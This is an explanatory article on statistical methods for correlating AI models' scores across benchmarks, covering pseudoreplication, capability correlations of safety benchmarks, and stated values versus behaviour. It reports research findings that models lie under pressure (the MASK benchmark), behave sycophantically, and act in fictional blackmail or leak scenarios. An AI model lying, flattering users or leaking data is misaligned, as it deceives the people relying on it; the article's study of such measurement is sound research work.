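# AI models as a statistical sample in correlational safety research

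## What it means to treat AI models as a sample

In correlational research on AI safety, researchers score a set of AI models on two measures and check whether the models that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The measures are often benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A correlation in which each data point is one AI model is called a cross-model correlation.

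The method is familiar in psychology, where the data points are people. Its assumptions about where data points come from fit models less well, because the people in a sample are mostly unrelated, while a sample of models may include a model, two customised versions of it and its predecessor.

### From a table of scores to one number

Suppose six models have taken a test of general ability and a test of safety, each scored out of 100. The scores are invented, and the ranks run from lowest to highest.

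| Model | Ability score | Safety score | Ability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 90 | 85 | 6 | 6 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The average ability score is 65 and the average safety score is 60. For each model, the analyst takes its distance from the average on both tests, multiplies the two distances, and adds up the products:

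r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The products sum to 900. The squared distances sum to 1,750 for ability and 1,000 for safety, and dividing 900 by the square root of their product keeps the result between −1 and 1. This gives r = 900 / √(1,750 × 1,000), or 0.68. Model F alone contributes 625 of the 900, because a single model can strongly affect r when a table has so few rows.

The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks, so it measures how well the two orderings agree. When no two models tie, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences in the table sum to 14, which gives 0.60. The Spearman correlation does not depend on the size of the gaps between models. If model F had scored 66 on safety instead of 85, it would still have ranked first and the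 Spearman correlation would still be 0.60, but the Pearson correlation would drop to 0.54.

Safety researchers repeatedly use this calculation to check what a safety benchmark measures and whether models' stated values go with their behaviour. If benchmark scores rise and fall with general ability, a better safety score may mean little more than a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed Spearman correlations between safety benchmark scores and general ability across 26 chat models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then correlated the answers with the models' behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters, leaving out one model that could not follow the task instructions.

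### What a row stands for

Each row in the data is one model, however many answers its scores are based on. Asking a model every question twenty times and averaging the results makes its scores less noisy but does not add rows. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. In a comparison that uses one average per model, the unit of analysis is the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) allows that a model's answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from its own range of outputs. They still come from the same parameters and training history, however, so counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size.

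Researchers disagree about whether a model resembles an individual. A model can answer in many personas, and some studies treat a single model as a population of respondents. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) find no consensus on the proper statistical unit and ask researchers to justify their choice explicitly. Researchers who compute cross-model correlations treat each model as an individual, as Jung and colleagues do.

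A developer first pretrains a model on large text corpora to produce a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour, for instance through instruction tuning (training on sample requests with good responses) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Post-training can change a model's scores considerably. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave an eighteen-item survey of beliefs about the world to the base model Llama 3.1 70B and to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had post-trained from the same weights. The base model's ratings of the world as good, safe and alive fell within the human range, while the post-trained model's ratings fell below it. A table of scores would list the two models in separate rows even though they share an origin.

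Lineage is the record of which models derived from which others, whether by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), merging the parameters of several models, or training on another model's outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. They fall into six separate trees by lineage, each containing a base model trained from scratch and its fine-tuned descendants. The study treats two models as dependent if they belong to the same tree and as independent otherwise.

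A model family is a looser grouping of models that share a developer and a base model or training recipe. Outsiders often do not know the recipe, and there is no standard rule for where one family ends, so each study has to state its own. For example, Jung and colleagues' list includes four Gemma models and two Gemini models, all from Google. An analyst could defend counting them as one family or two, and the choice changes the number of families in the study.

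### Population, sample and sampling frame

A correlation of 0.68 among models A to F describes those six models, but most researchers want to make a broader claim. The target population is the set of models, existing or possible, that a claim is about, and the sample is the set of models that the researcher scored. "More capable models do better on this safety test" could be a claim about the chatbots on sale this month, all models released so far, or models not yet built. Scores from the same six models would support these claims to very different degrees.

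The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher actually draws the sample. One such list is the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Sühr and colleagues say it lists about 4,500 models, many of which are built on very few pretrained ones. A frame can miss part of the population. A list of downloadable models, for example, omits every model that a company offers only through its own service. A frame can also include the same base model many times, because each fine-tuned version that somebody uploads is a separate entry.

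Statisticians can normally generalise from a sample to a population when the sample is drawn at random from a good sampling frame. *Sample size determination*, a guide for health researchers, defines a probability sample as one in which every unit has a known chance of selection. Neither of the two studies above drew its models this way. Ren and colleagues sought a diverse set so that no single architecture would skew the results, and Jung and colleagues sought a range of families, sizes and kinds of access. This variety is sensible, but it does not give any model a known chance of selection, so the basic assumption behind the usual formulas for generalising is not met.

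Even a random sample from a complete list of today's models would not by itself support a claim about future models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that specific research and commercial interests drive which models exist, so existing models are not a representative sample of possible models. Trott's own experiment used a population narrow enough to define exactly. It consisted of Pythia models in four sizes, with nine training runs per size that used the same data but different random starting points. Most safety researchers want to draw conclusions about a broader population. When very few independent models are available, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of the models tested.

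### Independence, and what three near-copies add

The standard formulas for a correlation's precision use the number of models and assume that each model is an independent observation. Models are independent in this sense if knowing how one deviates from the relation under study doesn't help predict how another deviates.

The best-fitting straight line through models A to F rises by about half a safety point for every point of ability. Model F, with an ability score of 90, has a predicted safety score of about 73 but scored 85, about 12 points above the line. Model D, with an ability score of 70, scored about 13 points below its prediction. If the six models are independent, knowing how far F lies above the line does not help predict where E lies. Two models can both be very capable and score well on safety and still be independent, because the line already accounts for the tendency of more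 capable models to score higher on safety.

Suppose F's developer releases three light revisions of it, with ability and safety scores of 91 and 84, 92 and 86, and 93 and 82. They lie roughly 11, 12 and 8 points above the original line, as anyone who had seen F's result could have guessed. The table now has nine rows, but the three new ones mostly repeat F's result. The effect on the correlation depends on which model has copies, and would be different if model D had three near-copies instead (69 and 48, 71 and 49, 73 and 47).

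| Models included | Count | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | 6 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| A to F, plus three near-copies of F | 9 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| A to F, plus three near-copies of D | 9 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The six original models have the same scores in both cases, and only one developer's releases differ. The larger count also makes the result look more certain than it is. A standard significance test on the Pearson correlation gives a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were unrelated) of about 0.14 for the six models. With the three copies of F included, the same test gives about 0.005, which many journals would accept as strong evidence.

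Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) defines it as treating observations as statistically independent when they are not, which can happen when a researcher measures the same subject repeatedly or when samples are nested in groups. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%. Genuine replication increases the sample size and pseudoreplication does not, and *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* treats this distinction as central to experimental design. The best-known consequence of pseudoreplication is false positives, but *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* (Jordan, 2018) adds that researchers may also apply their conclusions to the wrong population. In the invented table, for example, four of the nine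 rows come from one lineage when the copies of F are included, so the figure of 0.83 is weighted heavily towards that lineage, whatever population the researcher meant to study.

Real models are seldom such obvious copies, but models that are not copies can still be statistically dependent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shared architectures and shared providers were among the factors behind the overlap. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested eight models from six laboratories but did not call them independent draws, because the models share training data and training methods.

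### How samples of people compare

Psychologists, by contrast, can usually name a population and recruit many people from it. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Its makers calibrate the test on answers from a sample of such adults, and they can recruit more if the sample is too small. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a survey whose human norms came from 5,171 people.

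Human samples are also far from ideal, and it would be unfair to hold models to a standard that psychology rarely meets. Those 5,171 people were self-selected, English-speaking and mostly based in the United States. According to *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, representative samples of humanity are so hard to obtain that psychologists generally use convenience samples, made up of whoever is easiest to reach. *Unraveling honest responding*, a review of 121 survey experiments, counted 124 samples. Of these, 103 were not probability samples, including 52 convenience samples. Participants are not always independent of one another either. Some are siblings who signed up together, and others are undergraduates from one department who attended the same lectures.

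The two cases differ mostly in how easily researchers can find more independent participants or models. A psychologist who worries about shared schooling can record each participant's school and recruit from twenty others. A safety researcher can find plenty of variants of existing models, but not another twenty developers with their own data and methods. This shortage already affects which analyses researchers feel able to run. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha, two standard checks on human questionnaires, because both require a properly constructed sample of individuals and the team was unsure how to construct one from language models.

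## Measuring whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. Their 2024 study correlated each benchmark with a single measure of capability to find the ones that make safetywashing easy.

### Computing the capabilities correlation

The calculation starts from a table B with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. Ren and colleagues built one table for 27 base models and another for 26 chat models. Each has 12 columns, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The main analysis covers only open models, which anyone can download, partly because scoring several of the benchmarks requires the probabilities a model assigns to each answer,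 and these are hard to get for closed models such as GPT-4o.

Scores on some benchmarks spread much more widely than on others, so the next step is to standardise each column. The analyst subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − B̄ⱼ) / sⱼ

Every benchmark now has mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst then looks for a set of weights w₁ to w₁₂, with squares that sum to 1, for which the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

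Capabilities scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ

Reversing the signs of all twelve weights gives the same variance, so the analyst has to choose the signs that make a higher score mean a more capable model. Among the chat models, scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. These scores are meaningful only relative to the other models in the table.

The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' benchmark results and 78.3% in the base models'. This share follows almost entirely from the average correlation between benchmarks, so it shows little more than that models which do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the rest. If every pair of b benchmarks correlated at r, the first component would account for (1 + (b − 1)r) / b of the variance. The mean correlation between the twelve capability benchmarks was 0.675 for the chat models,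 so the formula gives 70.2%, close to the actual 70.8%.

A plain average of the twelve standardised scores would probably work nearly as well as the principal component. A commenter raised this on the forum LessWrong, where *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the work. adamk, one of the paper's authors, replied that he expected averages to produce very similar results, but considered the principal component more principled because it gives more weight to benchmarks that better distinguish between models.

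The safety side of the calculation is shorter. The analyst turns every safety score so that higher means safer. For a test of attacks on a model, for instance, the share of successful attacks becomes the share of failed ones. The capabilities correlation is then the Spearman correlation between the two columns:

Capabilities correlation = ρ(capabilities score, safety score)

Ren and colleagues also computed a compute correlation, which replaces the capabilities score with the amount of arithmetic that went into training the model. Where no published estimate existed, they used the approximation

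training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens comes out at about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Compute makes a useful check because it does not depend on anybody's choice of capability benchmarks. It is hardly a second, independent test, however, since compute and the capabilities score correlate at 0.965 among the base models.

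### The 2024 results

The paper prints correlations as percentages, so 82.2% stands for a Spearman correlation of 0.822. It is not a share of variance.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation, chat models | Compute correlation, chat models | Capabilities correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms in everyday situations | 82.2% | 81.6% | 70.3% |
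| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% | −31.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% | −65.6% |

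About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues noticed that ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy questions test what it tends to do, and they suggest that tests of knowledge are more likely to track capability. They also warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. One of their main criticisms is that verbal arguments about which safety problems are separate from capability predicted the correlations badly. For example, among tests of adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, older ones built on altered or deliberately tricky text had correlations of up to 81.5%, while those for three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training, had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%.

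The paper gives two reference points for a high correlation. Students' scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark in that range is about as closely tied to capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, but they don't derive that threshold, and some benchmarks fall between 40% and 67.5%, such as IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, at 57.8%. None of the tables gives a confidence interval. The chat models range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and the same benchmark would usually show a weaker correlation among a few models of similar strength.

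The 40% line also works differently depending on the question. The sign of the correlation matters for whether a benchmark could be used in misleading advertising. Larger models tend to do worse on the sycophancy questions, so no developer could pass off its model's size as progress against sycophancy. Whether a benchmark contains information that capability does not depends on the magnitude, and −66.8% is a strong correlation. Reversing the capability ranking predicts much of the sycophancy ranking. WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, is the extreme case. Its biosecurity questions have a capabilities correlation of −87.5%, because a higher safety score there means fewer correct answers.

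Ren and colleagues point out that a correlation near zero doesn't show that a benchmark measures a safety property well. The benchmark may hardly separate the models. On MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, most models scored around 100%, and rankings based on such small differences are largely noise.

### Correlation and slope

A diagram in the paper describes the benchmarks most open to safetywashing as those with a high correlation and a high slope. On LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist asked what slope added. For a straight line through the points, the slope equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

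slope = r × (s_safety / s_capability)

The slope differs from the correlation only in that it also depends on how widely the scores are spread. For the six invented models from the previous section, safety scores correlate with ability at 0.68, and the line rises by 0.51 safety points per point of ability. Suppose a second safety test ranks the models in the same order but puts each one only a tenth as far from the average of 60. The correlation is still 0.68, but the slope drops to 0.05. The gap of 50 ability points between the weakest and strongest models now corresponds to about 2.6 safety points instead of 26.

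Nobody could present a gain of 2.6 points as a breakthrough, even if it tracked capability closely. So nostalgebraist suggested reporting the correlation alongside the variance of the scores, or reporting only the slope, which directly measures how much a safety score rises with capability. adamk replied that the team had not thought closely about the choice and had used correlations as a standard measure across benchmarks. He agreed that the argument was more natural in terms of variance. If models of very different ability all score about the same, a technique aimed at the safety problem itself should change the score much more than scaling would, making the two effects hard to confuse. He thought this was usually but not always true in practice.

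The paper describes ETHICS as having a high slope and MACHIAVELLI a low one, with scores that changed little across the models. More capable models behave slightly worse in MACHIAVELLI's games, in a consistent order, but a reader who sees only the −49.9% in the table above might conclude that they behave far worse. Benchmarks use different scales, so an analyst who reports slopes should state the units, for example safety points gained between the weakest and the strongest model in the sample.

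### Whether a correlated benchmark measures capability

According to Ren and colleagues, a high correlation indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". For one of their examples the reason is plain from the algebra. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be correct, is a common measure of calibration, and across chat models it correlated with accuracy on MMLU at 95.5%. A second measure, the root mean squared calibration error, correlated at only 20.1% on the same questions. The Brier score splits into two parts:

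Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence. The second part shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right, even if its confidence is no better matched to its accuracy. Anyone comparing models by their Brier scores is therefore comparing accuracy to a large extent.

Reading the questions can supply a similar reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that stereotypes men as strong would answer "John", but a model that reasons poorly might too, and the accuracy score does not distinguish them. Across 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks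 than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

Without an argument of this kind, a high correlation could have other explanations, such as a common cause. The commenter shash42 objected on LessWrong that more capable models tend to be newer, and that newer models have had more safety work. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other. He added that the correlation could change as developers' practices change. If developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive without any change to its questions. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models with special safety training. adamk accepted that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection, and said that they depend on the choice of both models and capability benchmarks.

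The base models provide a partial check on this objection. They have had no safety post-training, so differences in post-training cannot explain why ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability at about 70% among them. Developers can still differ in how carefully they select pretraining data, which leaves room for a smaller common cause. Ren and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts written by people to get around safety rules. Resistance to these prompts had a capabilities correlation of −79.2% among base models but only −31.4% among chat models. A plausible explanation is that stronger base models are better at producing whatever a prompt asks for, and that developers vary in how thoroughly they then train chat models to refuse, which weakens the correlation. If so, the figure for chat models reflects how a particular set of companies trained their models as well as what the benchmark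 contains.

Capability may also have a real effect on safety. A model that understands a request better may be less likely to cause an accident, and a benchmark that records this improvement would be measuring safety correctly. Greater capability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. WMDP likewise tests for knowledge that could make a model dangerous.

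Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems whose benchmarks correlate highly with capability to be solved by ordinary capability progress, and to work on problems that will persist. This is sensible if the benchmark is in effect a capability test, or if capability itself improves safety, because a larger model would then score better without any extra effort. But if the correlation comes from a common cause, the advice is bad, because the scores have risen as a result of people working on the problem and may stop rising if those people move to other problems.

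A shared test format can also produce a correlation. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored the same way, such as by multiple choice or by a language model judge, tend to rank models alike. Shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than shared subject did. In the 2024 study, all twelve capability benchmarks and the version of TruthfulQA with the 81.2% correlation use a fixed answer key. When the chat models wrote their own answers and a judge scored them for truth, the correlation was 32.8%. Format does not explain the whole difference, because the judge could accept "I have no comment" as truthful. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

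### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA's high correlation with general capability led members of the same research group to build a test that does not reward knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as lying only if it contradicts its own belief, so a mistaken model that repeats its mistake under pressure is honest but inaccurate. A typical item has a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that pressures the model to state something false, and neutral questions about the same fact. The team asks the neutral question three times, adds indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and records a belief only if the answers agree. A language model judge extracts the position taken in each reply. In a hand-checked sample of 150 cases, the automatic verdict matched the human one 86.4% of the time.

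Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3%, much as TruthfulQA scores had. Honesty, defined as one minus the share of items on which the model lied, correlated with compute at −59.9%, so this safety property appears to get worse with scale.

Much of the negative correlation arises because ignorance raises a model's honesty score. Under this definition, a model without a consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, lied on 13.1% of items, was explicitly honest on 13.9%, and was evasive or had no stable belief on the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and was explicitly honest on 47.6%, the highest share of any model. Yet its honesty score was 73.4, below Llama's 86.9.

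Ren, Agarwal and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the analysis without the items on which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute stayed negative but weakened. It disappeared on a stricter score, which counts an item as a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts. In the published results for 32 models, accuracy has a rank correlation of about −0.55 with the honesty score, but about 0.10 with the share of explicitly honest answers. Both measures come from the same replies, and higher values mean more honesty on both. The paper's cautious conclusion that larger models are more accurate but not more honest holds in all these analyses, but the stronger claim that scale makes models dishonest does not.

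### Recomputing the correlations on newer models

adamk and colleagues warned in 2024 that capabilities correlations might not stay the same as models improve. They gave TruthfulQA as an example. Among early language models the larger ones did worse on it, because they had picked up more human misconceptions from their training data, and only later did scores begin to rise with scale. The team thought it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy. The figures in the table above therefore belong to the open models of early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5.

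*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) reports a related analysis of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It covers safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and measures capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one of the safety benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when the score was specificity, the share of safe records that the model labelled correctly. With R-Judge's usual headline score, F1, the correlation was 0.76. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, and a correlation would not reveal this flaw.

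Because Wang and colleagues added models in stages, their study also shows how much such figures can move.

| Relation | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and R-Judge specificity | 0.85 (9 models) | 0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and refusing or failing harmful agent tasks | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
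| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

The first two rows show how unreliable very small samples can be. When the team drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, although the correlation across all 18 was close to zero. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Among the 19 added models alone, capability and avoiding blackmail correlated at 0.07, which could mean that the old pattern doesn't hold for newer models. But the uncertainty interval for each change includes zero, and Wang and colleagues do not claim a difference between generations. They also found that correlations among models from the same developer varied in sign and averaged near zero.

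The broadest later test is the September 2026 study by Desai and colleagues, who ran 56 capability and safety benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. They compared the average correlation between benchmarks on the same subject with the average between benchmarks on different subjects, rather than computing a capabilities score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others on their own subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, meaning that more capable models did worse. These results broadly agree with the 2024 results for ethics and harmful conduct. The finding about bias is weaker than it sounds, because bias benchmarks often correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest correlation with capability is stronger.

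Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, and report that the findings held in both groups. This is better evidence of stability than anything in the 2024 paper, though it concerns the overall pattern and not the value for any one benchmark. They also published every model's answers to every question, so the designer of a new safety benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compute its correlations with the existing capability tests without rerunning those tests.

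## Correlating stated values with behaviour across models

A model can answer a questionnaire in minutes, while realistic tests of behaviour take much longer to build and score. If models that claimed to be fair also behaved fairly, a few dozen questions could replace many of those tests. To check whether stated values match behaviour, a researcher gives each model a questionnaire about some value and a task in which that value should show, then correlates the two scores across models.

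### Three questionnaires and three tasks

The 2025 study by Jung and colleagues follows this design for sexism, racism and morality. It takes its questionnaires from psychology and pairs each with a task that resembles ordinary chatbot use.

| Value | Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | Writing reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far the wording of the letters follows gender stereotypes |
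| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | Recommending neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Giving advice on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice in line with a given moral foundation |

The women in the letters are all named Kelly and the men Joseph, and the requests otherwise vary only in age and occupation. The morality questionnaire gives a separate score for each of five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Another model, GPT-4o, classified which way the advice leaned, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 88 of 100 answers.

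Jung and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on each model, with different random seeds. They averaged the results into one questionnaire score and one behaviour score per model, so each data point represents one model. The 16 models in the behaviour analysis come from only four developers: six from Google, five from Alibaba, three from Meta and two from Mistral.

If the questionnaires are valid for models, all the Spearman correlations should be positive. They were weakly to strongly negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly positive for the moral foundations. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its reference letters had the highest sexism score of all 16 models, 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyped difference in wording.

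The questionnaires correlated more strongly with one another. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47. Respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, which is the view of women as pure and in need of protection. Fairness correlated at −0.37 with openly hostile sexism. Research on people predicts the direction of all three correlations, and Jung and colleagues concluded that the expected relationships hold in models too. That conclusion seems too strong for a sample of 17 models. Even if the models were independent, the largest of the three correlations would have a p-value of about 0.06.

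The same caution applies to the weak correlations. With 16 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.6. The study gives good reason not to rely on these questionnaires without checking behaviour, but it does not show that the true correlations are close to zero.

### Other explanations for a negative correlation

Model size, rather than hypocrisy, could explain much of the negative correlation between models' scores on the racism questionnaire and the gap in their housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues noticed that the larger models in a family tended to score lower on the questionnaire but to show a wider housing gap. In the published scores, the gap rises from 0.01 for the smallest Gemma model to 2.37 for the largest, and from 0.86 to 3.21 across the Qwen 2.5 models. For the 14 models with a known number of parameters,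 size and the housing gap have a Spearman correlation of 0.79.

A model can steer Black users towards poorer neighbourhoods only if it has learned something about those neighbourhoods, which a model with one billion parameters may not have done. Larger models may also be better at recognising which answers on a racism questionnaire are acceptable. Steering and questionnaire scores would then both vary with model size, and the correlation between them would reveal little about whether a model's stated attitudes influence what it does.

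The choice of task also matters. The letter scores come from counting words on fixed lists, and the list of "communal" words, which are stereotypically associated with women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her research" therefore counts as communal language while "his research" does not, and this grammatical difference raises the sexism score.

The questionnaires have problems too. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. A score that depends this heavily on option order cannot predict much. They also suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" may set off guardrails that a request for a reference letter does not. If sensitivity to option order is the problem, a better questionnaire might still predict behaviour, but if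 guardrails are, any questionnaire that asks openly about a sensitive value is likely to fail.

### Between models and within one model

Even if the correlations had been strongly positive, they would have shown only that models which state a value more strongly also act on it more. Because this is a relation between models, it would not have established whether any single model acts on its stated values from one context to the next.

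An invented example shows how the two can differ. Models P, Q and R each state how cautious they are when advising on medicine, finance and programming, and a researcher scores how cautious their advice is. All scores are out of 10, and each cell lists them for medicine, finance and programming, in that order.

| Model | Stated caution | Actual caution, case 1 | Actual caution, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
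| P | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| R | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 7, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |

In case 1, the models average 3, 5 and 7 for both stated and actual caution. The correlation between models is 1, and a hospital that wanted the most cautious model could safely choose by questionnaire. But every model is least cautious in the subject where it claims to be most cautious, so the correlation within each model is −1. A user who relied more on R's programming advice because R claims to be especially careful there would be making a mistake.

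In Case 2, by contrast, each model's caution rises and falls exactly as it says, so its statements are a good guide to when it will be more careful. But the models that state more caution on average act with less, so the hospital, going by stated caution, would choose the least cautious of the three.

The sociologist W. S. Robinson made this point about people in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). He called a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. In the 1930 US census, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 across the 48 states. Among individuals the correlation was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The state correlation was negative mostly because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

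In a study of stated values, each model takes the place of a state and its answers take the place of the residents. (The "ecological validity" that Jung and colleagues test is an unrelated term from psychology, for whether test results carry over to real settings.) Robinson also showed how the correlations fit together:

r_all = η_x η_y r_between + √[(1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)] r_within

r_all is the correlation across all the observations, and η² is the share of a score's variance that lies between groups. In the invented example this share is 0.8 for both scores, so pooling all nine observations gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 in case 1 and −0.6 in case 2. An analyst cannot answer either question from a pooled figure, and one who saw only the 0.6 might conclude that the models broadly do as they say. The formula allows any combination of r_between and r_within, so a researcher who has measured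 one cannot infer the other. The same division applies one level up, to model families and the models within them.

The correlation between models helps a buyer compare products, but deciding whether to believe a particular model's account of itself in a new situation requires evidence from within that model. Jung and colleagues average over all the letters, cities and dilemmas, so their results apply only to comparisons between models.

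### Runs and personas as data points

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, seem at first to ask the same question as Jung and colleagues. They gave 12 post-trained models a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The models also completed tasks measuring risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two aspects of honesty. In the risk task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that a bad card loses points and ends the game.

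In the main analysis, however, the team looked at each model separately. Each model completed all the self-reports and tasks 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and three temperatures (a setting for how random the output is). Each run is one data point. The team tested whether a model's task scores were higher or lower in runs where its self-reported traits were higher, and whether the direction matched what research on people would predict.

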